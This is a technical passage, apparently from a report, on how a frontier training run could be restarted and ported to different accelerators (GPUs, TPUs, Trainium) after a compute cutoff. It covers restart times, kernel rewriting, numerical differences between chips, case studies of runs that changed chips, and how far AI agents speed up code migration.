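Runs that stay on their own cluster commonly recover in a few minutes. The table includes a demonstration in which Google deliberately shut down one worker process in a small training run. It also includes Lao and colleagues' restart of a 6.7-billion-weight model.

| What the researchers timed | Size of cluster | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Google: replacing one worker | 48 TPU chips | 1 min 50 s |
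| Lao and colleagues: restarting a run | 32 GPUs | 2 min 51 s |
| Wan and colleagues: loading under a new layout, with data position | 4,800 GPUs | 6 min 41 s |
| Salpekar and colleagues: restarting a whole run | 98,000 GPUs | Up to 10 min |
| Salpekar and colleagues: delay when only the affected copy restarts | 98,000 GPUs | 3 min |

Loading the checkpoint takes up little of the restart time in small runs. In Lao and colleagues' test, it took 12%, while setting up communication took 48% and other preparation took 40%. Setting up communication takes longer on bigger clusters. At Meta, it took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000.

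The fastest methods depend on machines that are still running, and after a cutoff the developer has none. Lao and colleagues can replace a machine in under ten seconds if a spare is ready, because the spare prepares in the background and then copies the latest state from the machine it replaces. *Direct Model State Migration for Elastic Training of Large Language Models* (2026) also describes moves that take seconds, in which GPUs send the model's state directly to one another. Meta's three-minute figure depends on the other copies of the model continuing to train.

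Slower restarts also depend on infrastructure that a developer loses in a cutoff. In Google's demonstration, about 50 of the 110 seconds went into waiting for a replacement worker, but the controlling program, the storage and most of the chips stayed in place. At Meta, getting machines for a full restart took at most five minutes because the company's own cloud already had them. A developer that has lost its provider may need months to get machines.

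On the new cluster, engineers also have to set up user accounts, drivers, storage access, monitoring and the system that starts jobs. Small incompatibilities can take time to fix. For example, two widely used checkpoint loaders didn't work with ByteDance's file system until Wan and colleagues added support for it. Google's demonstration failed at first with a larger model because the program passing the 135-gibibyte checkpoint to the chips had only 100 gigabytes of memory. Letting each machine read its own part of the checkpoint directly from storage fixed the problem.

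There seems to be no public measurement of how long this takes when a frontier run moves between providers, so the estimate of three to ten days is a guess. It comes from assuming that engineers can test four configurations a day at full scale and need 12 to 40 tests. The work should take closer to three days if the new cluster closely resembles the old one, and closer to ten if it has a different network or less memory.

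The developer would lose only part of those days, because the engineers can let the run train between tests once it is learning correctly. Ten days at 30% of peak speed instead of 40% would set the run back 2.5 days, plus the time spent stopping and restarting.

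## What has to be rewritten to move between GPUs, TPUs and other chips?

A developer that can't find 20,000 Nvidia GPUs may be able to rent Google TPUs, Amazon Trainium chips or AMD GPUs instead. It then has to port its training software, changing it to run correctly and fast on the new chips. The code that describes the model mostly carries over. Since October 2026, open-source software from Google and Amazon has let many models written for GPUs run on their chips with a few changed lines. Making them run fast is harder, because engineers have to replace kernels and communication code designed for the old chips. AI agents have translated single models six to eight times faster than people working alone, but there seems to be no published test of agents porting a whole training system.

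### The layers of a training program

Engineers describe the model in a framework, a library that supplies the basic operations and calculates the corrections to the weights. Most use PyTorch, which Meta created, and some use Google's JAX. A compiler translates the operations into instructions for a particular chip. When the compiler's version is too slow, engineers write a kernel, a small program that performs one operation quickly on one kind of accelerator. A communication library moves data between accelerators, and a scheduler assigns machines to the job.

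| Layer | Nvidia GPUs | AMD GPUs | TPUs | Trainium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model code | Usually PyTorch | Carries over | Mostly carries over | Mostly carries over |
| Framework | PyTorch | PyTorch's AMD version | PyTorch with TorchTPU, or JAX | PyTorch with TorchNeuron |
| Compiler | Inductor and Triton | The same, producing AMD code | XLA | Neuron Compiler |
| Kernels | CUDA or Triton | Triton mostly carries over; CUDA needs translation and retuning | Rewrite in Pallas or Helion | Rewrite in NKI |
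| Communication | NCCL | RCCL, which accepts the same calls | Google's library for TPU links | Amazon's library |
| Scheduler | Slurm or Kubernetes | The same, with new drivers | Has to reserve whole blocks of chips | The same, with new drivers |

Moving code from Nvidia's GPUs to AMD's takes the fewest changes. The two work in much the same way, and PyTorch programs still call the device "cuda", the name of Nvidia's programming system. AMD's tools can translate a lot of CUDA code automatically, but the result may be slow. Nvidia GPUs run threads in groups of 32 and AMD's data center GPUs run them in groups of 64, so a kernel tuned for one may divide its work badly on the other. Engineers also have to rewrite any code in Nvidia's low-level assembly language.

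For TPUs, the change can look just as small. *TorchTPU* (Van Greunen, Basile and Ko, 2026), a set of conference slides from Meta and Google, shows a training script that needs only three changed lines, all for choosing the device. But that script uses only standard PyTorch, and a frontier developer's program probably doesn't. For example, DeepSeek published DeepEP, a CUDA library for sending tokens to their experts and collecting the results. A developer that relied on something similar would have to replace it.

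Only part of the communication layer carries over. A PyTorch call to average the corrections works on any supported chip, because PyTorch passes it to that chip's library. But settings like those Meta chose for its GPU network don't apply to TPUs. TPUs connect directly to their neighbors in a two- or three-dimensional grid whose opposite edges also join, and engineers have to fit the parallelism layout to that grid.

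Large groups of recent TPUs usually come in blocks of 64 chips, so a copy of the reference model would fit more neatly on 64 or 128 chips than on the 80 it used before. Even on 64 TPU7x chips, the weights and corrections would take up only about 125 of each chip's 192 gigabytes.

The scheduler also has to allocate chips in these blocks. Google Cloud's *PyTorch on Cloud TPU* describes software that reserves a complete "slice", or connected group of chips, and starts all its workers together. A run that spans several slices can use the slower network between them only for data parallelism, much as Meta does between buildings.

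A checkpoint consists of numbers that any of these chips can use. A developer that stays with PyTorch can reshard the checkpoint much as it would for another GPU cluster. A developer that rewrites the model in JAX also has to match up the names and shapes of the weights. PyTorch's standard layer stores a matrix with one row per output, while Flax, a common JAX library, uses one row per input, so engineers have to transpose each matrix and its two optimizer averages. Forgetting to transpose a square matrix causes no error message, because its shape stays the same.

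### Attention on a GPU and on a TPU

A language model uses attention to draw on earlier text. For each token, the model computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To score each earlier token, it multiplies the query by that token's key, entry by entry, and adds up the results. It converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, then uses them as weights to average the values. The model does this in parallel in many separate "heads", which can each pick out different things.

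In PyTorch, attention can be a single line of model code, and that line is the same on every chip. The work underneath is very different. PyTorch's *Helion on TPU* reports a test with 8 sequences of 8,192 tokens and 32 heads. If every token is compared with every other, there are

8 × 32 × 8,192² = 17 billion scores.

At 2 bytes each, the attention scores take up 34 gigabytes. Writing them all to memory and reading them back wastes a lot of time, so fast kernels use a method called FlashAttention, which processes a small tile of scores at a time and keeps running totals instead of storing the full table.

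An Nvidia FlashAttention kernel won't run on a TPU, and a line-by-line translation wouldn't make a good TPU kernel because the two chips work differently. A GPU runs many threads at once, and its hardware manages much of the fast memory near them. A TPU has a few large units that work through a program in order. On a TPU, engineers have to specify when each tile of data moves from main memory to fast memory, ideally so that the next tile arrives while the chip is working on the current one.

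PyTorch compared two attention kernels on a TPU. The first fetches the keys and values again for each new tile of queries and reached 653 trillion operations a second. The second loads all of a head's keys and values once, about 8.4 megabytes here, and reached 892 trillion. With sequences four times as long, the second kernel ran out of fast memory, while the first still reached 695 trillion. The best kernel therefore depends on sequence length as well as the chip, and a developer that moves to longer sequences late in training might need both.

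Attention ran more than four times as fast with a tuned kernel, taking 20 milliseconds compared with 88 for code generated by Google's XLA compiler. According to PyTorch, compilers have trouble generating FlashAttention automatically. For plain matrix multiplication, the tuned kernel was no faster, taking 1.60 milliseconds compared with 1.53 for the compiled version. Since matrix multiplication makes up most of a language model's arithmetic, engineers can probably leave much of the work to the compiler and concentrate on a few kernels.

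Those few can still delay the run considerably. Suppose attention takes 15% of each update with a good kernel. If it takes 4.5 times as long without one, each update takes

0.85 + 0.15 × 4.5 = 1.53 times as long,

and the reference run's remaining 37 days become about 56. (PyTorch seems to have timed only the calculation that makes the prediction. Training also needs a kernel that works out the corrections.)

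PyTorch wrote the tuned kernel in Helion, a language that can produce code for both GPUs and TPUs and tests many settings to find fast ones. A developer whose kernels are already in Helion would have much less to rewrite. However, support for kernels that span several TPUs was still in development when PyTorch described the system.

### How TorchTPU works

PyTorch normally runs in "eager" mode, performing each operation as soon as the program reaches it. This makes mistakes easy to find, but TPUs work best when a compiler can combine many operations into one large program. Google's earlier software, PyTorch/XLA, recorded operations and compiled them later. According to *Introducing TorchTPU* (2026), the project team's announcement, PyTorch/XLA had no eager mode, compiled very slowly, and required engineers to mark which parts of their code to compile.

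Google began work on TorchTPU with Meta in mid-2025. Basile, Ko and colleagues (2026) described the design in *TorchTPU* in April, and Google released the code on October 20. The software adds the TPU to PyTorch as an ordinary device, through a slot that PyTorch reserves for outside hardware. Engineers can run a model eagerly to check that it works, then compile it for speed.

To compile a model, PyTorch first records its operations as a graph. TorchTPU then translates PyTorch's roughly 300 basic operations into StableHLO, a smaller set of about 110 that the XLA compiler accepts. XLA produces the program for the TPU and schedules how arithmetic and communication overlap. TorchTPU saves the finished program and reuses it after a restart. Without this, a cluster that fails 11 times a day would lose almost four hours a day if each restart required 20 minutes of compiling.

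Van Greunen and colleagues timed one training step of two small models in each mode, on a single TPU.

| Mode | How it runs | Gemma 3, 270 million weights | Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debug | One operation at a time, waiting after each | 2.9 s | 3.4 s |
| Strict | One operation at a time, without waiting | 0.64 s | 2.0 s |
| Fused | Combines operations as they arrive | 0.29 s | 1.4 s |
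| Compiled | Compiles the recorded graph | 0.047 s | 0.85 s |

On the same chip, the smaller model trained 62 times faster in the fastest of the four modes than in the slowest. Compiling doesn't always help that much. With the Llama model divided among eight TPUs, a step took 25 seconds in both fused and compiled modes.

TorchTPU also has to handle processes that run slightly different code. In PyTorch programs, one process often does a little extra work, such as writing a log. If TorchTPU combined that work with a communication step, the processes could run different programs and wait for one another forever. It avoids this by putting communication steps into separate small programs where necessary. PyTorch/XLA required every process to run identical code, so engineers had to find and remove such differences.

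In a test of 4,315 models downloaded from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, 2,968 (69%) ran on both an ordinary processor and a TPU. Of the rest, 289 failed because they used one of 14 operations that TorchTPU didn't yet support, 19 had bugs, and the others failed because of problems with the test scripts, the machines or the models themselves. According to *Introducing TorchTPU*, by October the software supported about 450 operations and the team had tested it on the 5,000 most downloaded models.

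Most of these are finished models running on one or a few chips, so the test is weak evidence about large training runs. Van Greunen and colleagues also trained the Llama model on 8 TPUs and then on 256, and found that the larger group processed text almost 32 times as fast. That run had only ten updates and used random data. Google Cloud provides stronger evidence. It says it has validated training of Qwen 3, an open model with 235 billion weights, on up to 8,192 TPUs, using a whole training system built on TorchTitan, PyTorch's reference training program. That is still less than half the number of chips the reference run needs, and Qwen 3 is about an eighth of the size of that run's model.

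A developer could adopt TorchTitan instead of adapting its own program, but it would then have to make sure TorchTitan handled its model, data and optimizer exactly as the old program did. There is a quick way to load a Hugging Face model into TorchTitan, but that method doesn't support dividing a model's experts among chips, which the reference run would need.

### How TorchNeuron compares

Amazon released TorchNeuron as a public beta on the same day Google released TorchTPU. *Introducing TorchNeuron* (Bshara, Hundt and colleagues, 2026) shows the same kind of change to a PyTorch program, with the device named "neuron". TorchNeuron uses the same slot in PyTorch as TorchTPU and also has eager and compiled modes. It also translates operations into StableHLO, then passes them to Amazon's own compiler. It runs on Trainium2 and Trainium3, but not on the first Trainium.

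TorchTPU seems to be further along than TorchNeuron. *Introducing TorchTPU* says that some of Google Cloud's largest customers already use it in production, including for training. TorchNeuron is still in beta, and AWS's *What is TorchNeuron?* lists three supported families of models with experts: DeepSeek, GPT-OSS and Qwen3. A frontier developer's own design wouldn't be on that list, though it might use the same operations. However, Wheatley (2026), in *Google unveils TorchTPU in a push to break Nvidia's stranglehold*, reports that Amazon contributed code to PyTorch itself to make several features less dependent on Nvidia's GPUs, which Google hasn't done.

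If TorchNeuron has no version of an operation, eager mode runs it on the CPU and prints a warning. The model still works, but it could be extremely slow if this happens often. In compiled mode, compilation normally fails with an error if the software can't translate an operation.

TorchNeuron's compiled mode also requires input sizes in advance. The Korean forum post *AWS, Trainium을 CUDA처럼 PyTorch 장치로 쓰는 네이티브 백엔드 TorchNeuron 공개* (2026) explains that each new size triggers recompilation, so AWS and Hugging Face strongly recommend padding inputs to a fixed length. TorchTPU used to have a similar problem, but Google Cloud now says engineers can give its compiler a range of sizes, which reduces recompilation. Ordinary pretraining mostly uses sequences of one length, so recompilation matters more in reinforcement learning, where the model's answers vary in length.

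Number formats can be another obstacle. AWS says that 8-bit formats require Trainium3. If a run did much of its arithmetic in 8 bits on Nvidia GPUs and moved to Trainium2, it would have to use 16-bit numbers instead, which take twice the memory and usually make the arithmetic slower.

TorchNeuron can compile a model on a machine that has no Trainium chip, which would be especially useful after a cutoff. A developer could find out which operations fail to compile while still waiting for its cluster. It would need at least a few chips to check the model's results or measure its speed.

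### What slows down code that already runs

*Introducing TorchTPU* says a model should run on TPUs immediately after the device name is changed, but can't reach peak performance with that change alone, because engineers may have chosen its shapes, operations and parallelism layout to suit GPUs. SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary* likewise notes that the kernels remain specific to TPUs.

In a mixture-of-experts model, the number of tokens that go to each expert changes with every batch. A GPU program can count the tokens and make a list of exactly that length, but van Greunen and colleagues warn that operations like this are a poor fit for TPUs, whose compiler needs every size in advance. Engineers can give each expert a fixed number of places and leave some empty, but if too many tokens go to one expert, the program has to drop some of them, and the model no longer trains as it did before.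 For a half-trained model, writing a kernel that handles groups of different sizes would be safer.

The attention heads can also be the wrong size for the new chip. Basile and colleagues say that many models use queries and keys with 64 entries per head, while current TPUs multiply matrices most efficiently at sizes of 128 or 256. The TPU does this arithmetic in a large grid of multipliers, and a head of 64 leaves at least half of the grid unused in part of the calculation. Engineers can simply choose a larger size for a new model.

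A half-trained model can't easily change the size of its attention heads. Suppose it has 128 heads with 64 entries each, or 8,192 entries in total. If engineers regrouped these as 64 heads of 128, the checkpoint would load without an error because the matrices would stay the same size, but each new head would add together the scores of two old ones.

For example, one old head might give three earlier tokens scores of 4, 0 and 0, while another gives them 0, 4 and 0. The first head would put about 96% of its attention on the first token, and the second would put as much on the second. A combined head would divide its attention about equally between those two tokens and couldn't treat them separately. Because this would happen in every layer, the model would lose much of what it had learned. It would need more training to recover, and might not recover fully.

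Engineers could also keep all 128 heads and lengthen each to 128 entries by adding zeros. The scores would stay the same because the zeros add nothing to them, but half of the chip's work would go to the zeros and it would run no faster. Letting training fill in the added entries would make the model larger and increase the computation needed for every token.

The sensible choice is to keep the old head size and accept lower speed. If this part of attention takes 10% of the time for each update at an ideal head size, and twice as long at a head size of 64, the remaining 37 days become about 41. Many developers wouldn't have this problem. The largest Llama 3 model, for example, uses a head size of 128, though OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models use 64.

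Basile and colleagues recommend getting a correct version first, then making it faster. A resumed run can likewise train slowly while engineers write better kernels. The engineers should first check that the model still learns properly, since even a correct port produces slightly different numbers. Tuning may take a long time. EconoTimes' *Amazon Plans TorchNeuron Beta to Bring PyTorch to Trainium Chips* (2026) reports that Amazon and Deepgram, a speech-technology company, improved the performance of certain workloads after months of tuning Trainium2.

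### How much AI agents help

The best-measured use of AI agents in this area is translating a model from one framework to another. *A Multi-agent AI System for Deep Learning Model Migration* (Nikolov, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that converts models from TensorFlow, an older framework, to JAX. One agent breaks the work into small steps, another assigns them, and a third writes and tests the code.

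For two models used in Google's products, an expert took about 16 and 32 hours to rewrite the code without the agents. Starting from the agents' code, an expert took about 2 and 5 hours, or 8 and 6.4 times as fast, to review and fix it until the model could be trained and was as good as the manual version. For small open-source models, experts estimated that the agents made them only 1.7 times as fast, because there was little work to save and they still had to read the code.

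Two models are a small sample, and the researchers may have produced the agents' instructions from the same two. If so, the agents would probably save less time on an unfamiliar model. In tests on six other YouTube models, the system included 82% to 95% of the required features for the small models but only 59% to 65% for the two largest. An AI judge assigned these scores using a checklist, and Nikolov and colleagues say that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that the code was correct.

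*Agentic Framework for Deep Learning workload migration via In-Context Learning* (Liang, Ingram and colleagues, June 2026) describes a second Google system, which converts PyTorch code to JAX and tests whether the translation reproduces the original's outputs. The original code is run first, and its weights, inputs and outputs are saved. The agent then loads the same weights and inputs into its translation, compares the new outputs with the saved ones, and corrects the code until they agree to within one ten-millionth.

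With this method, 91% of 11 model components passed a separate human-written test. Only 27% passed when the agent had instructions and could debug its code but lacked the saved outputs and worked examples. On ten complete repositories, with one or two small edits from a human expert, between 57% and 100% of the results matched. Four repositories reached 100%, while two large models from Meta's researchers reached 80% and 57%. Liang and colleagues say fully automatic translation of whole repositories is still to come.

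Both studies concern single models, and neither reports a run spread over thousands of chips. Nikolov and colleagues leave the steps beyond writing the code, including fixing unstable training, for future work. Liang and colleagues check a model's predictions but not its corrections. When they gave their agent excerpts from Google's large-scale training software, the details about dividing work among chips confused it, and it invented more functions that didn't exist.

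A developer may also not need this translation, because TorchTPU and TorchNeuron let it keep its PyTorch model and start on the kernels, communication and tuning. If it did switch to JAX, faster translation would shorten only part of the port. For example, if a port took 60 days, including 15 to translate the model, translating seven times as fast would cut the total to about 47 days.

Agents can write kernels too, though the public evidence is limited. METR, a group that measures AI abilities, built an agent that made GPU kernels 1.81 times as fast on average, at about $20 per task, according to *AI Agents Speed Up GPU Kernels 1.81x with Scaffolding*, a summary of the work. METR removed 45 poor tasks from an existing test and added 14 based on newer models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3. The baseline was ordinary PyTorch code on the same kind of GPU, so the result shows how much the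 agent sped up single kernels, not how well it could port them to other chips. METR used o3-mini and other models that are now far behind the best. Today's best models probably do better.

Rewriting kernels is a promising job for AI agents because software can check the results, comparing the new kernel's output with the old one's and timing how fast it runs. The developer would need only a few Nvidia GPUs to run the old kernel, and it could rent those even if it couldn't find 20,000. Google Cloud already offers agents that write and tune TPU kernels in a limited number of attempts. They are in preview and designed for running finished models, although TorchTitan has a guide for agents that bring new models into training.

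OpenAI's figures cover a wider range of real work. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of training-run monitoring tasks but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models for users.

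Porting probably resembles the inference work more closely, since both require fast code for particular chips. If so, agents would be better at watching the resumed run than at getting it to work on the new chips. The comparison is only suggestive, because OpenAI's tasks took place on systems the company already used and didn't involve a change of chip. A failed attempt may also leave an engineer with useful code. Still, unlike the results of Google's two translation studies, OpenAI's figures come from work on a frontier developer's real systems.

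## Does training behave the same way after a change of chip?

A run should keep learning normally on a different kind of chip if the engineers have ported it correctly. The results won't match exactly, because different chips round and add numbers in slightly different ways. But published training runs for models with up to 32 billion weights have changed chips without any lasting damage that their engineers traced to the move. The evidence is weaker for larger models, especially mixture-of-experts models. Reinforcement learning carries more risk, since small numerical differences between the chips that generate answers and the chips that do the training can ruin the model.

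### Why two chips give different answers

Chips store each number with a limited number of digits and round off the rest. A 32-bit number keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Near 100 million, the numbers it can represent are 8 apart, so adding 1 changes nothing, and the order of a calculation affects its result:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1.

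A language model adds up thousands of products for almost every number it calculates. The order of addition affects rounding, and it depends on the kernel, the compiler and the number of accelerators that share a layer. A compiler can also merge two operations and round once instead of twice. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes two programs that ran the same 8-billion-weight model on the same kind of GPU but gave its tokens different probabilities. One program split each layer across four GPUs and the other didn't. With kernels that add in the same order regardless of the split, every probability matched exactly.

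Fixing the order of additions doesn't guarantee matching results when the chips differ. Most of the arithmetic takes place in matrix units, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers at once, and manufacturers don't document how these units round. Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani (2026), in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores*, cite measurements showing that Nvidia's V100, A100 and H100 GPUs keep 24, 25 and 26 bits respectively while adding. The number of digits kept can change the total. In decimal, a chip that keeps four digits while adding 0.4 to 1,000 three times loses each 0.4 and gets 1,000, while a chip that keeps five gets 1,001.2, which it rounds to 1,001 at the end. AMD's MI100 keeps every digit of a small group of 16-bit products until it has added them. Khattak and colleagues conclude that matching results across devices "cannot be achieved by software control".

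Moving between GPUs from the same company can have this effect too. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) compares nine matrix multiplications on three Nvidia GPUs. The A100 and L40S gave identical results, but the H100's results differed from theirs in all nine cases because it uses a different instruction for this arithmetic. A developer that moves from H100s to Blackwell GPUs should therefore expect small differences, even though its software hardly changes.

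### Which differences matter

Rounding errors are mostly harmless if they point in random directions. They add a little noise to each update, but the choice of which batch of text to train on adds far more. Pretraining also tolerates small errors because the training text doesn't depend on the model. If one update goes slightly wrong, the next still pushes the model toward predicting real text.

Changing the chip can alter a model's individual answers without making them worse. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) tested AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts protein structures, on A100 and H100 GPUs with the same random seed. Changing the GPU altered the top-ranked prediction 10.7 percentage points more often than recompiling the program on an A100 did, but it had no detectable effect on how often the predictions were successful. The test used a finished model, so it doesn't provide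 direct evidence about training.

Evidence from training is similar. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), a report on Ant Group's Ling 2.0 models, compares the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) of Ling-flash-2.0 on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs and on another kind of GPU. The difference fluctuated around zero, and its average stayed within one-thousandth. However, the loss rose during the first 1,000 updates, which the report attributes to a change of data and to starting without the optimizer state.

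Errors that all point the same way are more dangerous. FP16, a common 16-bit format, can't store numbers below about 0.00006 at full precision. Khattak and colleagues found that the MI100 still handles these tiny numbers, while AMD's later MI210 and MI250 treat them as zero. If a weight's corrections were all about 0.00005, the weight would keep changing on the MI100 but stop changing on the later chips, and the program wouldn't report an error. Engineers usually avoid this by multiplying the corrections by a large factor and dividing it out later, but a factor that worked on the old chip might be too small on the new one. Many developers instead use BF16, another 16-bit format, which can store far smaller numbers.

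Numbers can also be too large for a chip's number format. The 8-bit format E4M3 comes in two versions on AMD GPUs, with maximum values of 240 and 448. A value of 300 fits in the second version but overflows in the first, where the program must cut it to 240 or record an error. If values overflow often, the loss can jump within a few updates.

*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), an earlier Ant Group report, is more pessimistic than the company's Ling 2.0 report. It warns that minor precision errors can accumulate over a long run and lead to significantly different outcomes on different hardware. The two reports don't necessarily conflict. The Ling 2.0 team saw small differences after working to match its calculations across platforms, and a hurried port could produce larger ones.

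### Why low precision and experts make models more sensitive

Formats with fewer digits produce larger rounding errors. BF16 keeps eight significant binary digits, so 256 + 1 gives 256. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, so the software multiplies groups of these numbers by shared scaling factors to represent a useful range. If two chips set those factors differently, many stored numbers change at once.

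A developer may have to change number formats because the new chip doesn't support the old one. Moving to a more precise format seems fairly safe. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a 12-billion-weight model that Nvidia trained on 10 trillion tokens, mostly in a 4-bit format. Switching to higher precision for the last 18% of training reduced its loss to that of a model trained in 8 bits. Switching only the calculations that make the prediction cut the gap in loss from 1.5% to 0.5%.

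Switching to a more precise format would slow training. Ant Group says that GPU efficiency was about 15% higher when it trained its largest Ling 2.0 model in 8-bit rather than 16-bit format. If the reference run lost a gain of that size, its remaining 37 days would become about 43. Switching to a less precise format would be riskier, because it would add errors that weren't present earlier in training.

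Mixture-of-experts models are sensitive to rounding errors because each token goes to only a few experts. Suppose a model scores two experts at 2.006 and 2.009 for a token and sends the token to the higher one. Near 2, neighboring BF16 numbers are about 0.016 apart, so a rounding error earlier in the calculation could easily reverse the order. The token would then pass through different weights, and the result could change a lot. This may not matter much for pretraining, since two experts with nearly equal scores may be about equally suitable.

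The KAT-Coder team compared the probabilities calculated by its training software and its generation software. The gap was about 0.008 for a mixture-of-experts model and 0.002 for a model without experts, according to Lu's 2025 summary, *LLM-RL Training Stability*. Changing the number format can have a much larger effect. In one configuration in *What Broke & Why* (2026), compressing the weights for generation changed the top expert choice 31% of the time. Changing chips while keeping the same format should change far fewer choices, but there seems to be no public measurement of how many.

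### Runs that changed chips midway

In three of the five cases in the table, the developers also changed something else around the same time, so the effect of changing the chip is hard to isolate.

| Model | Weights | Chips | Other changes | Loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 2 GPUs to a group of TPU v3s | None reported | Continued smoothly |
| MPT-1B | 1 billion | 8 Nvidia A100s and 4 AMD MI250s, alternating | None reported | Almost identical to runs on one kind |
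| Marin 8B | 8 billion | TPU v5e to v4 | Batch size, learning rate, position settings | Brief spike, then stable |
| Marin 32B | 32 billion | TPU v5p to v4 | Small change in batch size | Severe spikes much later |
| Ling-Plus | 290 billion | Five kinds of accelerator | Changes to the model's structure | Spikes and other instability during the project |

The cleanest test used MPT-1B. *Training LLMs with AMD MI250 GPUs and MosaicML* (Venigalla, 2023) describes three runs from the same checkpoint, each covering 1,000 updates and about a billion tokens. One used Nvidia GPUs, one used AMD GPUs, and one switched between them every 200 updates. Their loss curves nearly overlapped. MosaicML's software supplied the same global batch regardless of the number of GPUs, and it calculated each update correctly even though the two systems split the batch into portions of different sizes. The model also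 didn't use dropout. However, it was tiny by current standards, was not a mixture-of-experts model, and ran on at most eight GPUs at a time.

The GPT-2 example comes from *Switching Hardware Mid-Training Run*, a guide to Levanter, the training library that the Marin project uses. The guide recommends keeping the batch size and the total number of updates unchanged so that the learning-rate schedule stays as planned. If the batch doesn't fit in the new chips' memory, the program can process it in smaller portions and add up the corrections before updating the weights.

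Marin's own team changed much more when it moved its 8-billion-weight model. According to Marin's summary, the batch size rose by 50%, but the detailed settings show it tripled, from about 4 million tokens to 12 million. The team raised the learning rate by 70% and kept the optimizer state. It also changed how the model encodes each token's position, and blamed a brief loss spike on that change without investigating further. The model then trained on another 10 trillion tokens, so the move didn't do serious harm.

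The 32-billion-weight model is harder to interpret. According to Marin, its training moved to TPU v4 chips after 21,010 updates, or roughly 700 billion tokens. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) says the team only had to change a memory-saving setting slightly to get the run going again. The run had frequent loss spikes, and by 80,000 updates the team could no longer control them. The team tried limiting the size of updates, rebuilding part of the optimizer state and using a different optimizer, but none of these worked for long.

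The spikes stopped when the team added a step to the attention calculation that keeps queries and keys from growing too large. The loss recovered from this change within about 10 billion tokens. Since the run stayed on the same TPU v4 chips, the model's design was probably the main cause. The move might still have made a fragile model slightly less stable, and the team had no parallel run on the old chips to rule that out. A frontier developer could face the same uncertainty if its loss became unstable weeks after a move.

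Ling-Plus, the largest case, has 28.8 billion active weights. Ant Group trained it on 9 trillion tokens, using five kinds of accelerator with peak speeds from 120 to 989 trillion operations a second. The team encountered loss spikes, diverging losses and uneven use of experts, and says that both hardware and small changes to the model could affect stability. It also found that some operations needed for experts could be missing or behave inconsistently on certain platforms. These problems were manageable, since the finished model scored about as well as others of its size, but the reference run needs about 39 times as much computation as Ling-Plus did.

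A developer could also train one model on different chips at the same time. *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (2026) describes software that does this by sending data directly between the two kinds of GPU. This could help a developer that can get only half the GPUs it needs of each kind, though the developer would have to check both versions of its program and keep them working together.

### Checking a run after the move

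Engineers should begin with the smallest test that can reveal a mistake. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) describes a procedure for moving training to a different kind of accelerator. The engineers start with a tiny model on one device and compare the first loss, the model's outputs and the corrections to its weights. If these match, they add parallelism, more devices and a larger model until a difference appears. They needed it for a project with thousands of devices, where the loss on two hardware platforms diverged substantially before the official launch.

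The next step is to load the real checkpoint on both systems and give them the same batch. Engineers compare the outputs layer by layer to find where a difference begins, then compare the size and direction of the corrections to the model's weights. The results aren't expected to match exactly. To decide how much difference is acceptable, engineers can repeat part of the calculation in slower 32-bit arithmetic and measure how far each chip's result is from that one. If the old chip is off by 0.3%, the port is probably fine with an error of 0.4% on the new chip, but an error of 3% means something needs fixing.

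Then both systems train briefly from the checkpoint. At ten seconds per update, 1,000 updates of the reference run would take less than three hours on the full cluster. The difference between their losses should stay around zero, as it did for Ling-flash-2.0. Both systems must also read the text in the same order. In *MindVL* (2025), a report on training with Huawei's Ascend chips, the loss curves of two training programs almost overlapped after researchers standardized the data loading.

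For small models, engineers can set a stricter test. *TrainBridge* (2026) describes moving small language-model runs from Nvidia H100s to the Ascend 910C. The new program had to bring the loss on unseen text below 3.28 after the same number of updates as the original, using the same schedule and settings. A developer can't train its frontier model twice, but it can run this test on a small version with the same design.

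After a cutoff, the developer may have only the new system, but it can still do most of these checks.

| Check | With both systems | Without the old cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs and corrections for one batch | Compare them directly | Rent a few chips of the old kind, or use 32-bit arithmetic as a reference |
| Short continuation | Run both from the same checkpoint | Replay from an earlier checkpoint and compare with the old logs |
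| Small model | Train it on both | Compare with results saved from earlier experiments |
| Test scores | Test the same checkpoint on both | Compare with scores recorded before the cutoff |

Renting a few old chips would be cheap. One copy of the reference model fits on 80 accelerators, which would cost about $3,800 a day at the assumed rent. Those 80 could calculate outputs and corrections but couldn't also hold the optimizer state. A set of 240 accelerators could hold everything and would take about 14 minutes per update, so the developer could compare around 100 updates a day for about $11,500.

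If no old chips are available, software that imitates them could help. Khattak and colleagues published programs that imitate the matrix units of several AMD and Nvidia GPUs, and the AMD versions matched the real hardware on 10 million sets of random inputs. Engineers could use these programs to check whether rounding in one operation explains a difference between the old and new chips' results, but running a whole frontier model this way would be far too slow.

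Once the run is under way, engineers watch the loss, the size of the corrections to the model's weights and the model's test scores, because finding a faulty kernel early reduces the training they have to repeat. Ant Group used test scores to check new clusters for its Ling models, and its testing system's results differed by less than 0.5% on average between clusters. During 8-bit training, Ant Group's software also repeated some calculations at higher precision to measure how many numbers rounding had turned into zero and how much it had distorted the rest.

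### The added risk in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, generation software produces the model's answers, a grader scores them, and training software makes the tokens in good answers more likely. The size and direction of each update to the weights depend on how likely the model was to choose each token. Generation and training usually use different kernels and parallelism layouts, so they can calculate different probabilities from the same weights.

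Small differences build up over a long answer. If the training software gives every token a probability 0.1% higher than the generation software does, its probability for a 1,000-token answer is

1.001¹⁰⁰⁰ = 2.7 times as high.

Random differences of the same size would mostly cancel out, leaving a typical gap of about 3%.

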